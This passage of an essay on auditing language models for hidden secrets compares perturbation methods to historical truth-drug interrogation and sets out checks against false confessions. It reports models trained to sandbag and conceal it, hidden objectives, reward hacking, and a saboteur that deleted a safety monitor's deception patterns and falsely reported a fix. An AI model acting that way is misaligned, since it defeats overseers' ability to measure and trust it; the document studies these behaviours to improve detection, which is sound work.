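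The most direct parallel with narcoanalysis is the danger of leading questions. The prefill "My secret is:" is like the policeman's question about the money, but more forceful. The psychiatrist at Fort Dix could only pretend that a man had already confessed, whereas a prefill puts the start of a confession into the model's own answer. Steering a model with the vector for a suspected secret is more like Sargant's therapy, because both supply content that the subject then presents as its own.

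### What researchers can do only with a model

People change during questioning. Some Fort Dix soldiers became angry as they woke, and some defiantly admitted their guilt because they assumed they had already given themselves away. An auditor, by contrast, can restart a model from the same weights thousands of times, ask each copy one question, vary the wording and count how often each answer occurs.

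In Hawaii in 1928, a chauffeur confessed under scopolamine to a kidnapping and murder. In a second interview under the same drug, he said he was innocent, and a court later convicted someone else. The interviews had given the police contradictory answers and no way to choose between them. Running a model a thousand times would show how often it gives each answer. If 22% of the runs named the same secret, the margin of error on that figure would be less than three percentage points.

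But a thousand runs of one model are still a study of one subject. Repeated runs reduce the role of chance, but they do not remove errors that the model makes consistently, such as the invented researcher who appeared in about half of the amplified texts about cakes. They also do not show how another model would react to the same perturbation, just as Redlich's healthy volunteers were a poor guide to his guilt-ridden ones.

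It is also easier in models than in patients to separate the effect of a treatment from the effect of believing in it. A patient who receives an injection responds both to the drug and to the belief that it is a truth drug. Gottschalk reasons that a drug given in secret should have its usual effect minus the placebo effect. Perturbations are secret in this sense unless the prompt mentions them. To measure the effect of belief alone, an auditor could tell an unaltered model that it had been altered to make it honest. This might produce confessions, because models learn from human writing, which includes many stories about truth serums.

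A random perturbation of the same size controls for the general effects of damage. Its human equivalent would be another drug that intoxicates people just as much. Intelligence officials made roughly this comparison when they concluded that their cannabis extract was not much more effective than alcohol and caffeine. In models, random weight changes matched amplified reasoning on some planted secrets but not on others. A tie means that the chosen direction added nothing, but the perturbation may still have had an effect, because random damage has effects too.

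An even better control is a copy of the model that lacks only the secret. No equivalent exists for a human suspect, but researchers can easily make such a copy if they planted the secret themselves. An auditor who does not know what a commercial model is concealing cannot make one, and an earlier version of the model will differ in many other ways.

### Where the likeness is only verbal

Much of the vocabulary of narcoanalysis describes human motives. Redlich and colleagues concluded that the powers that force people to confess or resist "are within us", and guilt was one of the main ones. At Fort Dix, trust in the psychiatrist and fear of discovery also mattered. A model may have learned to write like a guilty or frightened person, but that does not explain why adding numbers to its weights changes its answers. Researchers have to examine the weights and activations to explain that.

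The methods also differ in how much they resemble a drug. Random noise is the most similar, because it disturbs everything at once. Weight amplification exaggerates what a model learned in one stage of training, but no drug exaggerates what a person learned in one particular year. An ideal honesty vector would act on honesty alone, which no drug does. The poor record of barbiturates is therefore some reason to doubt noise, but hardly any reason to doubt steering.

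"Confabulation" is the most misleading of the shared words. Distillations explains that people partly reconstruct a memory each time they recall it, and that recalling it can change it. Repeated questions can therefore leave a person with a lasting false memory, which House missed because he pictured memory as a store of fixed answers. Questioning a model does not change its weights, so a leading question cannot affect the next conversation. It can still distort the rest of the current one, because the model continues from the text so far.

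False statements from patients and models also have different uses. Psychiatrists valued a patient's fantasies because they could reveal what he feared or wished for, and the soldier who threatened his dead stepfather may really have hated him. There is no comparable reason to look for a hidden wish in a model's errors, though they can be informative, often about its training data. When amplified models assumed that their users were Chinese, the likelier explanation was that they had been trained on a large amount of Chinese text.

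## What happened when auditors did not know the answer in advance?

The psychiatrist at Fort Dix could not tell which of a soldier's two contradictory stories was true, and an auditor questioning a commercial model has much the same problem. Researchers who have planted the word "gold" can search a thousand answers for it, ignore everything else, and know when to stop looking. An auditor who does not know the word has to consider every odd remark and allow for the possibility that the model is hiding nothing.

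Researchers test methods without this help by playing blind auditing games. One team plants flaws in some models, and a second team looks for them without knowing what they are. In December 2025, Taylor and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic published the results of such a game for sandbagging.

### Two teams and five models

A red team of three or four people built five models. A blue team of about the same size had to say which models were sandbagging and on which tests. The tests covered reasoning problems, programming, hacking, graduate-level science, and tic-tac-toe against a perfect player. A referee enforced the rules and judged the arguments.

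The blue team had the models' weights and test transcripts, but no information about their training. It was not allowed to compare the five models with one another or try to identify the public models they came from, because the game was meant to resemble an audit of a single unfamiliar model. It could compare each one with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model it knew to be honest.

Each sandbagger had to score at least ten percentage points higher on some test when given its password, which proved that it had the ability. An honest model could score no more than five points below the model it came from, since a bigger drop might be unnoticed sandbagging. The red team could also train harmless oddities into any model to mislead the blue team, but it was not allowed to train models to defeat tools that read activations.

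The sandbaggers were Cedar and Oak, the password-locked versions of Llama 3.3 70B described earlier. The red team trained Cedar to match the small Llama's probabilities for every next token, so its mistakes looked like those of a weaker model. In one question, Cedar had to count the musical instruments in a list that also included a couch and four chairs. It worked through the list plausibly and answered 8, but with its password it correctly answered 11. Oak's "password" was two-space indentation in the description of its tools. With the usual four spaces, it underperformed on hacking tasks.

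The blue team had 160 person-hours for the first phase and 80 for the second, and could train the models only in the second. To win, it had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to each sandbagger and at most 50% to each honest model, and support every accusation with reasonably clear evidence.

| Model | What it was | Suspicion in phase one | Suspicion in phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
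| Cedar | Sandbagger on many kinds of task | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on hacking only, with the same oddities as Baobab | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, but overused double negatives and repeated multiple-choice options | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, but sometimes switched to Greek, Chinese or Arabic while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest; the small Llama, padded with layers that do nothing | 95% | 95% |

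In the first phase, the blue team was right only about Oak. It suspected all three honest models and wrote that, of the five, only Cedar should be deployed. In the second phase, it was right about Cedar and Maple but changed its mind about Oak. Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated its percentages to meet the conditions for winning, which would explain why so many are just beyond 50% or 90%.

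Tossing a coin for each model would get at most one right about 19% of the time, so the first result doesn't prove that the methods were worse than guessing. But calling all five models honest would have scored three out of five. Even the correct verdict on Oak was partly luck, because the team was most suspicious (92%) of Oak's performance on reasoning problems, where it wasn't sandbagging, and less suspicious (75%) of its performance on hacking, where it was.

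### Why honest models looked guilty

Yew was the same model as the blue team's honest reference, apart from the useless layers. These layers made Yew look bigger, so the team expected it to be more capable. The team found it suspicious when Yew repeated commands that had already failed, although small models make this kind of mistake.

An AI agent that read Baobab's answers to the science questions made a similar error, confabulating an explanation for ordinary mistakes. Baobab got 49.9% of the questions right, well above the reference model's 30%. The agent suggested that Baobab had aimed for a score near half to seem neither weak nor strong, and it mistook faulty arithmetic and garbled words for deliberate nonsense. This reasoning could make almost any score look suspicious.

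The blue team also tried many prompts, expecting sandbaggers to improve more than honest models. Some of the prompts, such as Bible verses, should not have helped an honest model. But Cedar improved less than Yew, and apparently irrelevant prompts often raised honest models' scores just as much. Attempts to get the models to incriminate themselves also failed. When Taylor and colleagues checked after the game, the sandbaggers had incriminated themselves no more often than the honest models.

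The most useful method in the first phase was probing the models' activations for signs of deception. The probes gave Cedar high scores on many tests, and did so more consistently than for any other model. But they also reacted to the double negatives in Baobab's and Oak's answers, as the red team had hoped. The blue team could not tell these false alarms from real warnings, so it gave the probes little weight and ignored a correct warning about Cedar.

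### One correct demonstration

In the second phase, the blue team fine-tuned four of the five models, each time on a single transcript of Claude Opus solving a problem from one of the tests. It made many training passes over the transcript and kept the version of the model with the highest test score. This raised Cedar's scores above those it achieved with its password, with the largest gains on the tests where it had sandbagged most. After the game, the same training raised Oak's hacking score by 35 points.

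One solved problem cannot teach a model how to solve dozens of different ones, so most of the ability must already have been there. Training can probably make Cedar produce the good answer most easily by weakening its habit of imitating the small Llama, which also improves its other answers. But honest models can also perform below their best, perhaps because they give up early or use tools clumsily, and a good example can correct that. Baobab gained ten points on the science questions, and the honest reference model gained ten on one set of reasoning problems. Some of the improvement is also luck from keeping the best of many versions, as it is with noise. At tic-tac-toe, most models reached nearly 100% because the opponent always made the same replies, so they could copy the winning moves.

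Even for a model that really was sandbagging, the gain from the demonstration was a poor measure of how much ability the lock suppressed. Oak's password raised its hacking score by only 13 points, less than the demonstration did, so the demonstration must have brought out ability that the lock was not suppressing.

The blue team hoped that demonstrations of one task would raise a sandbagger's scores on other tasks more than an honest model's. But a programming demonstration raised the reference model's reasoning score by ten points, as much as a reasoning demonstration did. The team decided Oak was probably honest, partly because its hacking score did not rise after demonstrations of other tasks. The team ran out of time before training any model on hacking, or training Yew at all. Later tests suggest that this training would have corrected the team's verdicts on Oak and Yew, though probably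 not on Baobab.

Removing sandbagging was therefore easier than proving it. A developer measuring a model's capability can train it on a demonstration and use the higher score, whatever the reason for the lower one, but an auditor who claims that a model is sandbagging has to rule out ordinary underperformance. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this kind of training in dangerous-capability tests, but warn that it needs tasks for which someone can write a correct solution. The training might also fail on a model that does well whenever it recognises training and underperforms elsewhere. It is even harder to use for uncovering a hidden fact, because an auditor cannot write a correct disclosure without already knowing the fact.

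*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* trains fewer of the weights, which may reduce false alarms. When the researchers trained all the adjustable weights on blatant examples of a behaviour, models with and without it both learned it. When they trained only 5% of those weights, four of five test models learned their own hidden behaviour almost completely but not the others'. The method also worked on an ordinary Qwen model that sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. Training 5% of the weights produced 64% of the full effect for that habit, but no effect for angry outbursts or recommending hard drugs. The auditor still has to guess the behaviour to write the examples, and the researchers have not tried the method in a realistic audit.

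### How far the game's results extend

Before the final game, the blue team had 40 person-hours for a trial game with five simpler models. It caught one of the two sandbaggers, was moderately suspicious of the other, and accused no honest model. The honest models had no planted oddities, and the sandbaggers were easier to detect because they had not learned to imitate a real weaker model. The blue team therefore did poorly in the final game partly because the red team did its job well. A model that began sandbagging without anyone intending it might be easier to catch, especially if it wrote out its reasons.

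Ten models and one audit team are too few to estimate how often any method works. Taylor and colleagues did not try noise until after the blind contest.

Cedar and Oak may not "know" that they are sandbagging, since they learned to imitate a weaker model without being given a reason. Cooney and colleagues later asked both models yes-or-no questions about sandbagging. When asked if it was trained to sandbag only on hacking tasks with tools, Oak correctly said yes. But Cedar also said yes, which was wrong, and so did the original Llama 3.3 70B, which nobody had trained to sandbag. When asked whether it was trained to imitate a weaker model on tests, Cedar wrongly said no and the original Llama wrongly said yes. Without the original Llama's answers for comparison, Oak's answer would look like a precise disclosure. Three other models, one from Google and two from OpenAI, answered all 11 questions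 correctly.

### Looking for a hidden objective

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an earlier blind game, described in the 2025 paper *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to do whatever reward models (programs that score answers during training) rate highly, and to conceal this aim. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three of the four audit teams discovered the aim.

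This success rate is not comparable with the blue team's because Marks and colleagues did not include honest models as decoys, so the teams could not lose by wrongly reporting a hidden objective in one. Asking directly would have done little to distinguish honest models from those with hidden objectives. When Cooney and colleagues questioned a Llama model with a hidden objective of this kind, it answered that it had a "hidden objective" but not a "secret objective", and the ordinary Llama gave the same two answers.

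An AI agent can play an auditing game repeatedly without remembering the answer, which people cannot do. The agent in Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* could chat with the model, search its training data and use tools for reading its activations. It solved the Marks game in 13% of attempts and tended to fixate on its first ideas. Combining the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. These figures may be too high, because the developers had used the game to improve the agent.

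A second agent received a description of a behaviour and had to build a test for it. In 88% of attempts, its test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The gap between 13% and 88% gives some idea of how much it helps to know what to look for, although the tasks also differ in other ways.

A blind audit at Anthropic in January 2026 went much better than the sandbagging game. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work and prepared two benign ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts of conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. A human researcher then reviewed the agent's reports and some of the most suspicious transcripts, and classified all five models correctly within two hours.

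The agent exposed only one of the three saboteurs in its summaries. It had usually flagged the other two models' sabotage in individual transcripts, but these findings disappeared when it averaged over thousands of conversations, many of which contained other misbehaviour. Even the benign versions misbehaved more than Anthropic's released Claude models.

These saboteurs had not learned to hide what they were doing. When a user asked one of them to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, it deleted the patterns the monitor used to detect deception and reported that the problem was fixed. An auditor can cite an action like that as evidence, but Cedar's wrong answers contained nothing as incriminating.

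### Benchmarks for auditing agents

AuditBench contains 56 models for comparing auditing tools. Sheshadri and colleagues had an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 audit every model 16 times with each toolset, or 896 audits per toolset. The agent ended each audit with ten predictions about the hidden behaviour, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right, so nine wrong predictions did not affect the result. Because every model has a hidden behaviour, the benchmark cannot measure how often a tool would lead the agent to report one in a model that has none.

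Activation steering is the only perturbation method among these tools. The benchmark's honesty vector made the agent less successful, but a second vector, made by contrasting prefills that invite a confession with ordinary ones, did better than chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours. A vector made this way might well make clean models confess too, and the Llama model behind AuditBench already confesses falsely without steering. When Cooney and colleagues asked it about four of the benchmark's behaviours, it confessed to each in 17.5% to 20% of its answers, compared with at most 2.5% for two Qwen models.

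Finding good evidence did not always lead the agents to the right conclusion. One AuditBench model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that only passes the given tests. A tool for reading its activations pointed to the format of programming-contest problems, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code. Another model becomes peppier as a conversation goes on. The agents read summaries that described this directly and mistook it for flattery. An auditor who already knew the behaviour would have recognised it in the evidence in both cases.

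*Introspection Adapters* (2026) trains a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, to make a model report behaviours it has learned. The adapter has the best reported results on AuditBench, even though the behaviours there differ from those used to train it. Because it alters the model being questioned, the adapter is a perturbation. Like a steering vector, it needs to be tested on clean models to see whether it makes them report behaviours they never learned.

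*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) includes harmless models, which AuditBench lacks. Its agent audited eight maliciously fine-tuned GPT models and five harmless ones, 20 times each, and gave each a risk score. Giving the agent more tools made the malicious models' scores higher and more consistent, but it also raised the scores of some harmless ones. A developer using the agent would have to set a threshold that balances missed attacks against false accusations.

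Another approach is to question a copy trained on the suspect model's answers. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) trained ordinary Llama models to imitate AuditBench models' answers to everyday requests. The copies picked up the hidden behaviours more readily than the concealment. A prompt pressing for disclosure drew confessions in 65% of the copies' answers on average, compared with 22% of the originals'. A blind auditing model read three answers at a time and had to describe the hidden behaviour or conclude that there was none. It identified at least the topic 78% of the time for the copies and 38% for the originals.

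These results come from models that learned their behaviour from documents and received the weaker training against confession. With the stronger training, confessions rose only from 0.3% to 7%. Prasanna and colleagues suspect that these models could no longer describe their own behaviour, so a copy would have little to disclose.

They also trained a copy on answers from a model with no planted behaviour. For 12 of the 14 behaviours, this control confessed in at most 1.5% of its answers. For the other two, seeking emotional attachment and self-promotion, it confessed in 16.5%. When pressed to name a goal, it often invented one about keeping users engaged or promoting its fictional developer. The copies of models that had these two behaviours confessed in 100% and 97% of answers. A high confession rate was therefore still good evidence, but a single confession was much weaker evidence.

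## How can an auditor tell a disclosure from an artifact?

Six checks can help an auditor decide how much to trust a single confession from a perturbed model. The early checks can show that a statement is worthless as evidence, and the last can show that it is true.

### Start with a model that has no secret

The auditor first applies the same perturbation to a clean model, which is a comparable model without the secret, and gives it the same questions and the same number of attempts. The share of the clean model's answers that look like disclosures is the false-alarm rate. If the suspect model's answers look like disclosures about as often, the perturbation or the questions are producing them.

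The clean model should be built from the same original model as the suspect model and have had similar training. It also has to stay about as coherent as the suspect model under the perturbation. A model that writes only fragments cannot produce a false confession, so counting its fragments would make the false-alarm rate look too low.

A small difference in this rate can change what a confession is worth. The false-alarm rates in the following example are invented, because few studies of perturbation have measured them. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is hiding something. If it is, each perturbed answer has a 25.5% chance of disclosing the secret, which is the best rate Hopkins and colleagues measured for the word "gold" with amplification alone. After one answer that looks like a disclosure, the probability that the model has a secret is

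*P = (prior × disclosure rate) / (prior × disclosure rate + (1 − prior) × false-alarm rate)*

With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the probability that an apparent disclosure is real is 0.0255 / (0.0255 + 0.045), or 36%. With a rate of 0.5%, it is 0.0255 / (0.0255 + 0.0045), or 85%. The same words from the same model are therefore probably a false alarm at the higher rate and probably a disclosure at the lower one. If only one model in a hundred has a secret, the probability is just 34% even with a false-alarm rate of 0.5%.

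An answer without a confession is much weaker evidence. It lowers the probability that the model has a secret from 10% to about 8%, because three out of four answers from a model with a secret also contain no confession.

An auditor needs many answers to measure a low false-alarm rate. Finding no false alarms in 256 answers from a clean model rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 1.2%. At a false-alarm rate of 1.2%, a positive answer has a 70% chance of being a real disclosure. Ruling out rates above 0.5% takes about 600 answers with no false alarms.

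### Compare a random perturbation of equal size

An auditor can apply the same perturbation to a clean model to measure how often it produces false confessions. Applying a random perturbation to the suspect model then tests whether the effect depends on the chosen direction or would result from any damage.

"Equal size" can mean two things. Hopkins and colleagues made their random weight changes as large as the real one. But two changes of the same size can have very different effects, because a model is much more sensitive to some directions than to others. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, therefore matched steering vectors by their effect. They adjusted the strength of each vector until it changed the model's output probabilities on unrelated prompts by the same amount:

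*κ = average of KL(p_ordinary ‖ p_steered) over the unrelated prompts*

KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. The researchers set the strengths using only the unrelated prompts, so they could not favour the real vector by tuning it on the behaviour under test.

Their real vector was meant to make Qwen3-14B less likely to tell users what they want to hear. They compared it with three kinds of control vector, using 320 of each.

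| How they made the control vectors | Controls with a larger effect than the real vector | Controls pointing broadly the same way as the real vector |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 0 of 320 | None |
| Random mixtures of the eight directions in which activations vary most | 0 of 320 | 7.8% |
| The real training pairs, with the two sides of each pair swapped at random | 4 of 320 | 25.3% |

"Broadly the same way" here means a cosine of at least 0.5, where 1 is the same direction and 0 is a right angle. Random directions are easy to beat because nearly all of them are at right angles to the real vector. Swapped-pair controls can be too hard to beat because swapping often leaves much of the original direction in place. All four controls that outperformed the real vector had cosines above 0.8 with it. A tie with such controls therefore doesn't show that a vector is meaningless, and an auditor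 should report how similar the controls were to it.

The number of controls also limits how strong a result can be. If none of 100 random vectors matches the real one, the probability of this happening by chance is about 1 in 101. Correcting for three kinds of control triples this to about 3%. Luo and colleagues had set a threshold of 1%, which 100 controls could not have met, so they used 320.

Reversing the vector is an easier control. If an honesty vector increases confessions and its reverse reduces them, damage alone is a poor explanation, since both vectors damage the model. Reversing Luo and colleagues' vector changed its effect from +4.2 to −3.9. This control also catches vectors that do the opposite of what they are labeled as doing. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) reports that on three of four tasks, vectors made by the standard method of subtracting averages pushed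 the model the wrong way at most layers. An auditor should therefore test an "honesty" vector on questions with known answers before using it to look for secrets.

### See whether the answer follows the secret

A clean model may differ from the suspect model in more than the secret, but researchers train twin models identically except for what each one hides. If a perturbation makes the twin hiding "gold" write "gold" and the twin hiding "moon" write "moon", the answer depends on the secret. If both write "gold", something the two models share is producing the word.

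Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, made this comparison with sets of 20 Taboo models, each hiding a different word. Their method subtracts the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's, without perturbing either, and uses another trained model to describe the difference in words. For most of the 20, the secret word appeared far more often in descriptions of that model than in descriptions of the other 19.

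The word "book" was the main exception. With Qwen2.5-7B, it appeared in 40% of the readings from models that were hiding other words. Each reading consisted of four descriptions, and a single mention counted. Without the comparison to those other models, the model hiding "book" would have looked like one of the method's best successes.

Twins can also expose a bias that a random perturbation would miss. For example, amplified reasoning might steer any Taboo model toward the topics of money and metal.

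### Recognising a secret is easier than identifying it

Experimenters only have to recognise a secret that they planted, but an auditor has to identify one without knowing it in advance. A method can therefore work in experiments and still fail in an audit.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an amplified model writes 256 reasoning traces. The secret word, "gold", appears in 65 of them and a wrong word, "money", in 80. The experimenters, who know the secret word, report a success rate of 25%, up from 3% without amplification. An auditor who doesn't know it counts the mentions and wrongly reports "money".

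This could easily happen, since Hopkins and colleagues' model also named "money" before "gold". Counting mentions favours words that are common in any search of this kind. The auditor should instead look for words that the suspect uses unusually often, which requires a comparison:

| Word | Suspect's traces | Traces from a model hiding "moon" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "money" | 80 of 256 | 78 of 256 | 1.0 |
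| "gold" | 65 of 256 | 5 of 256 | 13 |

The comparison reverses the ranking, but one twin is not enough, because the "moon" model might use "gold" unusually rarely for an unrelated reason. An auditor with 19 twins could check whether the suspect uses a word more than any of them. This happens by chance one time in 20 for any given word. If the traces contain 1,000 different nouns, about 50 will pass by chance, so the auditor should also require a large gap between the suspect and the twins.

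The number of guesses also matters. An auditor who may name ten words would probably include both "money" and "gold", and a scorer with the answer key would record a success. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the AI agents in AuditBench, which had ten guesses each, still struggled to come up with the right hypothesis from a large space of possibilities, though checking a hypothesis was easier. Listing ten candidates is not the same as identifying the right one, but the list can still be useful if the auditor can test each candidate.

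### Increase the strength gradually

If the fragile-concealment hypothesis is right, one answer should become more common as the perturbation gets stronger, while the model can still handle ordinary questions. If the perturbation is only damaging the model, many candidate answers should become more common together, mostly at strengths where its ordinary answers also get worse. The auditor therefore needs to measure how often each candidate answer appears and how well the model answers ordinary questions at every strength.

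A sweep also gives the auditor many chances to find something striking, so the best setting will look better than it is. One solution is to choose the strength on one set of questions and test it on another. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) did this for seven behaviours in four models. For each, Raj chose the strength that had the largest effect while keeping the loss of accuracy on three standard tests within a fixed limit, then repeated all the measurements at that strength on new questions.

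A setting passed the second round if the new questions confirmed both its effect and the limited loss. When the loss limit was one percentage point, only 37.5% of the chosen settings passed. With a limit of three points, 72.7% passed, and raising it to five helped little more. Settings that preserved accuracy on the three tests sometimes damaged other abilities, and effects measured on multiple-choice questions did not always carry over to free writing. Since auditors mostly read free writing, they should measure coherence there too.

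An auditor who doesn't know the secret can follow the same procedure by using unrelated questions to choose the strength. The auditor must not try many strengths on the question about the secret and then keep the most interesting reply.

Failing this check is only weak evidence against a statement, because amplified reasoning worked within a fairly narrow range of strengths. A coarse sweep could therefore miss a real disclosure or catch it at only one setting.

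### Repeat the test, but don't count the same evidence twice

A statement that appears with only one noise pattern in a hundred may be due to chance, but chance is a poor explanation if the statement appears with many patterns and in response to questions that do not suggest it. Amplification has no random pattern to vary, but the auditor can change how strongly it affects each layer. The auditor should also vary the wording of the questions and, in each one, allow the model to answer that it has no secret.

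Repeated answers from one perturbed model are not independent. Their sampled tokens differ, but they come from the same weights, the same perturbation and often the same prompt. If one of these causes a mistake, it can cause the same mistake in every answer.

In the earlier example, with a false-alarm rate of 5%, one positive answer raised the probability of a secret from 10% to 36%. If further answers were independent, three positives would raise it to 94%. But suppose the 5% is an average across clean models, four fifths of which never give a false alarm while the rest give one in 25% of their answers. Three positives would then raise the probability only to 37%, and 65 positives in 256 answers would still raise it only to 36%.

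The first positive answer rules out a clean model that never gives false alarms. Further positive answers show only that this model gives them about a quarter of the time, which is equally typical of a model with a secret and a clean model prone to false alarms. To tell these apart, the auditor needs to test more clean models or try a method that is unlikely to cause the same false alarms.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues found an extreme case of repeated evidence. They ran each model on 20 prompts and read its activations at several points, including some before the user's prompt began. A model computes a token's activations from that token and the text before it, so these early activations were identical for all 20 prompts. Success rates there were mostly 0% or 100% because the 20 readings were the same reading repeated. In a later experiment with seven models and two training runs, a changed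 result for one model in one run could move the average success rate by about seven percentage points, however many prompts the researchers used.

### Look for support in the unperturbed model

The checks so far can make a statement hard to dismiss as an artifact, but they cannot show that it is true. To show that, the auditor needs evidence that does not depend on the perturbation. Police needed the same kind of independent evidence when a drugged suspect told them where he had buried a body.

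The most useful evidence is usually the model's ordinary behaviour, which the auditor can try to predict from the statement, much as experimenters check that a model uses its planted secret. If the statement names "gold", for example, the unperturbed model's hints should point to gold. The auditor should write down the prediction beforehand and test it on a clean model too. A vague prediction, such as that the model will sometimes be evasive, will come true for almost any model.

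The unperturbed model sometimes supplies the evidence on its own, as the Chinese models that Casademunt and colleagues studied occasionally did. An auditor could search many of the unperturbed model's answers for a claim that the steered model made, then check that claim against public records.

If the developer allows it, an auditor can search the training data to find where a statement came from. But a match only shows that the model could have learned the statement, not that the model was concealing it. For example, the fictional Dr. Elena Rodriguez appeared in the training documents, but nobody had trained a model to conceal her.

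Evidence from a model's activations needs particular care. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found signs that tools for describing activations in words may draw on their own knowledge instead of information in the activations. If such a tool's output is that a model is thinking about gold, that description may come from an association the tool itself learned.

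After their sandbagging game, Taylor and colleagues also had difficulty interpreting the models with a sparse autoencoder. In Cedar, which was sandbagging, a feature described as "acknowledging potential for incorrect information" was more active during tests than in ordinary chat, but it correlated only weakly with the amount of sandbagging. In the original, honest Llama model, the most active feature during the same tests was about refusing an unethical request, although none of the tests involved a refusal. If the blue team had seen this feature in a suspect model, it might well have counted it as evidence of sandbagging.

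If strong evidence supports a perturbed model's statement, it no longer matters much whether the model was disclosing a secret or guessing well, because the auditor has a lead that turned out to be right. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that agents auditing their models may find problematic behaviours that nobody planted, because the original Llama model already had some. Reporting one of these behaviours counts as a wrong answer on a benchmark, even though it would be a finding in a real audit.

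### Which checks work on a real model?

Nobody knows whether a commercial model has a secret or what that secret is, so an auditor can make only some of the comparisons.

| Check | Is it possible for a real model? | What can replace or supplement it |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model | Rarely, because nobody can guarantee that a comparable model has no secret | Earlier versions, similar models from other developers, and questions about secrets the suspect is very unlikely to have |
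| Random perturbation | Yes, with access to the weights or activations | The same vector reversed |
| Twin models | No | Copies of the suspect that auditors train to hide different harmless secrets |
| Range of strengths | Yes | Coherence and accuracy on unrelated questions |
| Seeds and wordings | Yes | A second method that is unlikely to make the same errors |
| Independent support | Yes for behaviour, but only with the developer's help for training data | Public records |

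Auditors can partly make up for the missing twins by training secrets into copies of the suspect themselves. They could train one copy to hide "gold" and another to hide "moon", then apply the method to both. If the method recovers neither word, its failure to find a secret in the suspect is very weak evidence that there is none. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* uses a similar stand-in. Its aim is to stop models from behaving better because they recognise a test. It studies steering on a model trained to behave differently during tests, in a way meant to imitate how the habit might arise naturally.

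Luo and colleagues followed the same logic when they tested whether any vector could pass their checks. A vector that steers a model from English to French passed in both a Qwen and a DeepSeek model, so impossibly strict checks could not explain later failures.

The secrets in planted copies may be unusually easy to extract, as with other model organisms. The copies also inherit whatever the suspect model was already hiding. If a copy trained to hide "moon" outputs a confession that it favours a particular company, that may be a confabulation or a disclosure of the original model's secret. The rate of such confessions is therefore only an upper limit on the false-alarm rate.

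An auditor could more easily ask the perturbed model about implausible secrets, such as which airline it secretly promotes or which lighthouse it is protecting. If the model readily supplies names, its answers to more plausible questions deserve little trust. But *Fuzzing LLMs Sometimes Makes Them Reveal Their Secrets* argues that this kind of calibration has a limit in human lie detection, because a detector that works on known lies will not necessarily work on the question "are you a Russian spy".

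### Are there reliable signs of suppressed knowledge?

Hopkins and colleagues suggest that frequent backtracking by a perturbed model, with phrases such as "wait" and "I should not say", may indicate suppressed knowledge even when the final answer reveals nothing. If so, backtracking would at least give an auditor a reason to keep looking.

Amplification by itself causes backtracking. Models learn to write "wait" and "actually" when they learn to reason, and amplifying that training produces more of both. Frequent backtracking in an amplified model may therefore mean only that the amplification worked. In the published trace, the "wait" comes just after the model rejects "money", a wrong answer.

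"I should not say" is more specific, but a model playing a guessing game might write it without having a secret word, just because such games have rules. An auditor should count these phrases in a clean model and in twins under the same amplification. Recording the text just before each phrase would also help. If the "gold" model breaks off after "gold" much more often than after "coins", and the "moon" model doesn't, the pattern points to a particular word.

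Even a genuine sign of concealment may not reveal what the model is concealing. Blasi Núñez and colleagues searched their descriptions for the secret word and for phrases about concealment, such as "hint", "reveal" and "can't tell". In three of the four original models they used, the points in the text that yielded the secret word tended not to yield these phrases. They suggest that a short description has room for only one dominant idea. They also warn that the phrase results depend on their list, which includes some phrases that are common in ordinary writing.

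Each of the other possible signs needs its own control. If a model refuses a question about a recent event, the auditor can change the date. If it switches to Chinese, the auditor can check whether a clean model from the same developer does too. If it remarks that it is being tested, the auditor can check whether it also says this when given ordinary requests.

### Who decides that an answer is a disclosure?

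Researchers usually use a program to grade answers when there are hundreds or thousands to read. The simplest programs search for a keyword. If the secret word is "gold", they count it as disclosed whether it appears as the model's answer, in a list of ten guesses, or in a statement that the word is definitely not gold. They miss answers that give the word in another language or spell it with spaces between the letters.

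Language model judges can take context into account, but they make other mistakes. Luo and colleagues compared an automatic judge with three human raters. It had a macro-F1 score of 0.562, on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives each category of answer equal weight. The judge failed the standard they had set in advance, so they did not use its verdicts to decide whether a vector had passed.

A judge can also mistake repetition for importance, as the auditor who counted mentions of "money" did. Blasi Núñez and colleagues used their method on a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Most of the descriptions opened with a remark about format, such as "Blog-style article tone", and only some went on to mention finance. The judging model treated the recurring remarks as the main finding and rarely identified the harmful advice.

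A grader must also check whose view a sentence expresses. When Casademunt and colleagues had censored models complete a document without a chat template, the completions often contained false claims but presented them as what a censored model would say. A grader that ignores this framing would mark an honest account of censorship as a lie.

Even a fairly accurate grader can undo the benefit of a low false-alarm rate. In the earlier case, a positive answer was 85% likely to be correct. If the grader also flags 2% of the answers that contain no disclosure, the effective false-alarm rate rises from 0.5% to about 2.5%, and a positive answer is only 55% likely to be correct.

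To measure such errors, people should grade a random sample of answers themselves. Hopkins and colleagues list human review of flagged answers as a next step. This would catch false alarms, but the sample should also include unflagged answers, since some may contain disclosures. Graders should see answers from the suspect and comparison models in random order, without labels, because a grader who knows which model is under suspicion may interpret the same vague sentence more harshly.

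### What an audit should report

Auditors often cannot run every check, and readers need to know which ones they skipped. Luo and colleagues kept a record of every failed, aborted or replaced run, which is a good rule for audits too. Before anyone treats a perturbed model's words as evidence, the report should state:

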